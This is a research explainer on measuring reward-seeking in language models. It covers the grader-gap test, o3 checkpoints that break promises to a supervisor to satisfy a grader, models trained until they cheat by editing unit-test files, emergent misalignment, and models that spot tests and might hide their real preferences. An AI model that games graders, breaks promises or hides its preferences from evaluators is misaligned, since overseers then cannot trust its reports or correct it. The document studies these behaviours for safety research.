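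A version of the test with only one party per model did not work. When the researchers tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, they fine-tuned the model on documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties conflicting preferences blocks this inference.

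If R is the share of valid answers that use comprehensions, the score is

grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, user wants loops) − R(grader wants loops, user wants comprehensions)

Different kinds of behaviour give these results:

| Behaviour | First copy uses comprehensions | Second copy uses comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the grader | 100% | 0% | +100 points |
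| Always follows the user | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
| Follows each half of the time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always uses comprehensions | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Ignores the documents and keeps an even mix | 50% | 50% | 0 |

As with the linguistic bias score, a result near 0 has several possible causes. A clear positive gap is easier to interpret because a fixed habit affects both copies equally, so it cancels out.

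For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues converted each share R to log-odds, ln[R / (1 − R)], before subtracting. A model that already uses comprehensions 98% of the time can increase that share by at most two percentage points, but its log-odds can still rise a lot. To avoid infinite values, they estimated R as (k + 1) / (n + 2) when k of n answers had the feature.

### How far later versions of o3 sided with the grader

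The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the model that OpenAI released. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

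Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clearest on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises. The evidence was mixed on two other sets that the researchers discuss in detail, and they do not know why.

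They calculated a probability of 1.000 that the average gap had increased for each pairing with the grader. This figure accounts for chance variation in each copy's answers but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because each combination had only one run.

A further experiment replaced code style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with gaps in log-odds calculated from the reported percentages:

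| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.21 |

Some of the late checkpoint's written reasoning fits this interpretation. In one example, the model recalled that the leadership regarded broken promises as a serious failure, considered whether the grader would pass an honest admission of defeat, and decided to break its promise. The researchers chose that example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

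The documents' effect may have been unusually large because they described situations much like the test. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest overall. The overall increase in honesty can't explain the difference between the two copies, since both were trained on documents about honesty. The pattern also appeared in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report.

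All of this evidence comes from one training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking only under some conditions, or the method may have failed to detect it in Olmo. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training settings extensively before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from an unsuitable setup.

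### Checking the test on models with known goals

A control task shows whether a model can detect a feature. A test of goals needs a similar check that it can detect a goal the experimenter already knows. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party for all three. For example, the model trained to please the grader favored the grader over the user by 81 points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

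The test was less successful with the model trained to please users. On three of the four sets of tasks, this model slightly favoured the grader over the user. The researchers point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and that this model had learned its assigned goal least well. It had still moved towards the user compared with the original. The test therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model's preference than at showing which party the model favours overall. The main claim about o3 concerns such a change.

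The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained independently. Redwood rewarded the models for passing unit tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. This training fitted both a narrow rule, "edit the test file", and a broad one, "do whatever the grader rewards". A model's beliefs about the grader should affect whether it writes comprehensions or loops only if it learned the broad rule. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

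Redwood separately had the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi, which is consistent with its larger change. Kimi's change may also have been smaller because the documents described OpenAI's grader, which a model from another company might not treat as its own.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning on harmful examples raises the same question of how far a learned rule extends. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, sometimes claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans.

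The fine-tuning data fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". Questions unrelated to code can distinguish them, because a model that had learned only the first rule would answer those questions as it did before fine-tuning. Most of the model's answers to them were still acceptable but some were not, so it followed neither rule consistently.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues helps identify what the model had learned. It kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The narrow rule "write insecure code" still fits these examples, but "act against the user's interests" does not, because the user gets what they asked for. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the broad effect depended on what the code implied about the assistant's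 behaviour towards the user.

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could learn the narrow rule by itself. They added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour outside the subject of the harmful examples, and the model then learned to misbehave only within that subject. It could therefore learn either rule, but without the penalty it learned the general one.

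The general solution also reached a lower training loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances. The model's preference for it may therefore reflect a slightly better fit to the fine-tuning data as well as the model's inductive bias.

Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misaligned behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model after it learned to exploit its reward. The rules the model might have learned include "use this exploit", "do whatever earns reward" and "ignore what people intended". An increase in general misbehaviour counts against the first rule but does not distinguish between the other two, because both could lead the model to misbehave in a test that seems to reward misbehaviour.

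Developers can change which of these rules fit, without adding disambiguating examples, by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. This technique, called inoculation prompting, works like the security class in Betley and colleagues' experiment, because a permitted exploit no longer fits the rule "ignore what people intended". Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

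### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If several goals earn the same reward, which one will spread? In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe the result. Let L be the log-odds that a model shows a behaviour, and let g be the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within the group. Then L changes with each batch of training by

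dL/dt = κη × g

where κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Adding up the changes gives

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + κη × (total advantage over all batches)

This resembles the logarithmic form of the odds formula, with reward in place of evidence. The Beam researchers fitted the constant to one run and compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 runs. They found that a behaviour's starting frequency and advantage together predicted its later frequency better than starting frequency alone.

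A behaviour can also become more common during training without being rewarded itself. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gave some actions a trait that the reward function ignored. Training made the trait more common when it tended to occur in high-quality actions and rarer when it tended to occur in low-quality ones. An increase in a behaviour during training is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted it as a goal.

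Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to work out when training should select for reasoning about reward, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

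A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that in every environment a model starts out 100 times as likely to use a local trick as to work out what the grader wants, and that both earn full reward. Suppose also that each batch multiplies the odds of a successful strategy by 1.01, and that training lasts 1,000 batches. A local trick gains only from batches in its own environment, while reasoning about the grader gains from all of them:

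| Environments | Batches per environment | Growth of each local trick | Growth of reasoning about the grader | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 21,000 times | 21,000 times | 100 to 1 for the trick |
| 2 | 500 | 145 times | 21,000 times | 1.4 to 1 for reasoning about the grader |
| 10 | 100 | 2.7 times | 21,000 times | 77 to 1 for reasoning about the grader |

The calculation assumes that what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others, and that local tricks do not carry over at all. Real models will fall in between. The gains also slow once nearly every attempt succeeds, because the scores in a group no longer differ. Helping the user is also a general strategy, so varied environments alone give reward-seeking no advantage over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something that users don't want.

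In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough. Apollo Research report that they verified trait selection decomposition empirically on several training pipelines and models. This is evidence that the framework correctly accounts for changes in traits, but it does not show whether variety makes actual models seek reward. The most direct test would hold compute fixed, train models on different numbers of environments, and measure the grader gap in each.

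Variety also favoured the more general rule in the question-forming networks, though in that case it was the rule the experimenters wanted.

### Confounds in tests of goals

A model that does not believe the documents will have no grader gap, whatever its goal. Højmark and colleagues searched all of their models' answers and found no clear cases of doubt. But a model must also recall the belief at the right moment, and they found low recall on some tasks.

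Differences in how often a model recalls the documents could look like a change in its goals. Suppose a model sides with the grader 80% of the time when it recalls the documents, and is unaffected by them when it doesn't. When the documents are recalled, the two copies use comprehensions in 80% and 20% of answers, a gap of 60 points. If that happens on 20% of tasks, the overall gap is 12 points. If a later checkpoint recalls them on 60% of tasks, the overall gap is 36 points, although the model's preference between the parties has not changed.

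The flat results for pairs without the grader do not rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and OpenAI's leadership would show no gap between them however well it remembered the documents. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer. They concluded that neither these nor several other confounds adequately explained the increase.

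A reward-seeking model can side with the user because it recognises a test. When the researchers put a conflict between the user and the grader in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another identified the grader's stated preference as a trap. An experimenter who counted only the final choices would have recorded both as evidence against reward-seeking.

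Models may also reason about oversight without deciding whether they are in a test. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside a scenario's story, and notes that models sometimes use "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably. Checking whether a model mentions a test would miss some of this reasoning. Højmark and colleagues taught the preferences through fine-tuning partly so that the model would not suspect a test, but acknowledge that a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its real preference.

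A lack of skill is less of a concern for the experiments on code style. Any competent programmer can write both a loop and a comprehension, so a model that chooses one could probably have written the other. In the promise test, the early checkpoint broke its promise far more often before fine-tuning than after, so it was able to use the forbidden tool. But a model also needs to understand who its grader is. An early checkpoint with only a vague idea of this could have a small gap for that reason, and the gap would grow as its understanding improved. This would still be a real increase in reward-seeking as the researchers define it, but it would not mean that the model had come to care more about reward.

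The hardest confound to exclude is a third goal that predicts the same choices, like the counting rule that Wilson and Frank found in the middle-symbol task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that fit training equally well. For example, a model might want its developers to deploy it, and please the grader only because a high score makes deployment more likely. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count this as reward-seeking, since their definition covers models that seek approval either for its own sake or as a means to something else. These two kinds of model could behave very differently when a high score no longer helps the second kind get what it wants. An experimenter could separate them by adding documents in which the grader's scores don't affect which model gets deployed.

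Another goal the model could have learned is "write the best code". It could then follow the grader because it considers the grader a good judge of code. In one of the synthetic documents, the grader treats comprehensions as a sign of expertise, and solutions that use them have a 96% pass rate on quality checks. The researchers matched the documents for length, number and tone, and gave the other parties reasons for their preferences too, but they accept that differences in how convincing the documents are could still favour one party.

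They reply that such differences cannot explain changes between checkpoints, because every checkpoint learned from the same documents. This holds only if all the checkpoints respond equally to the differences. Training on code that must pass automatic checks could make a model more sensitive to pass rates, and the gap would then grow even if the model still aimed to write good code. One could test this explanation by adding the same pass rates to the users' documents and removing them from the grader's.
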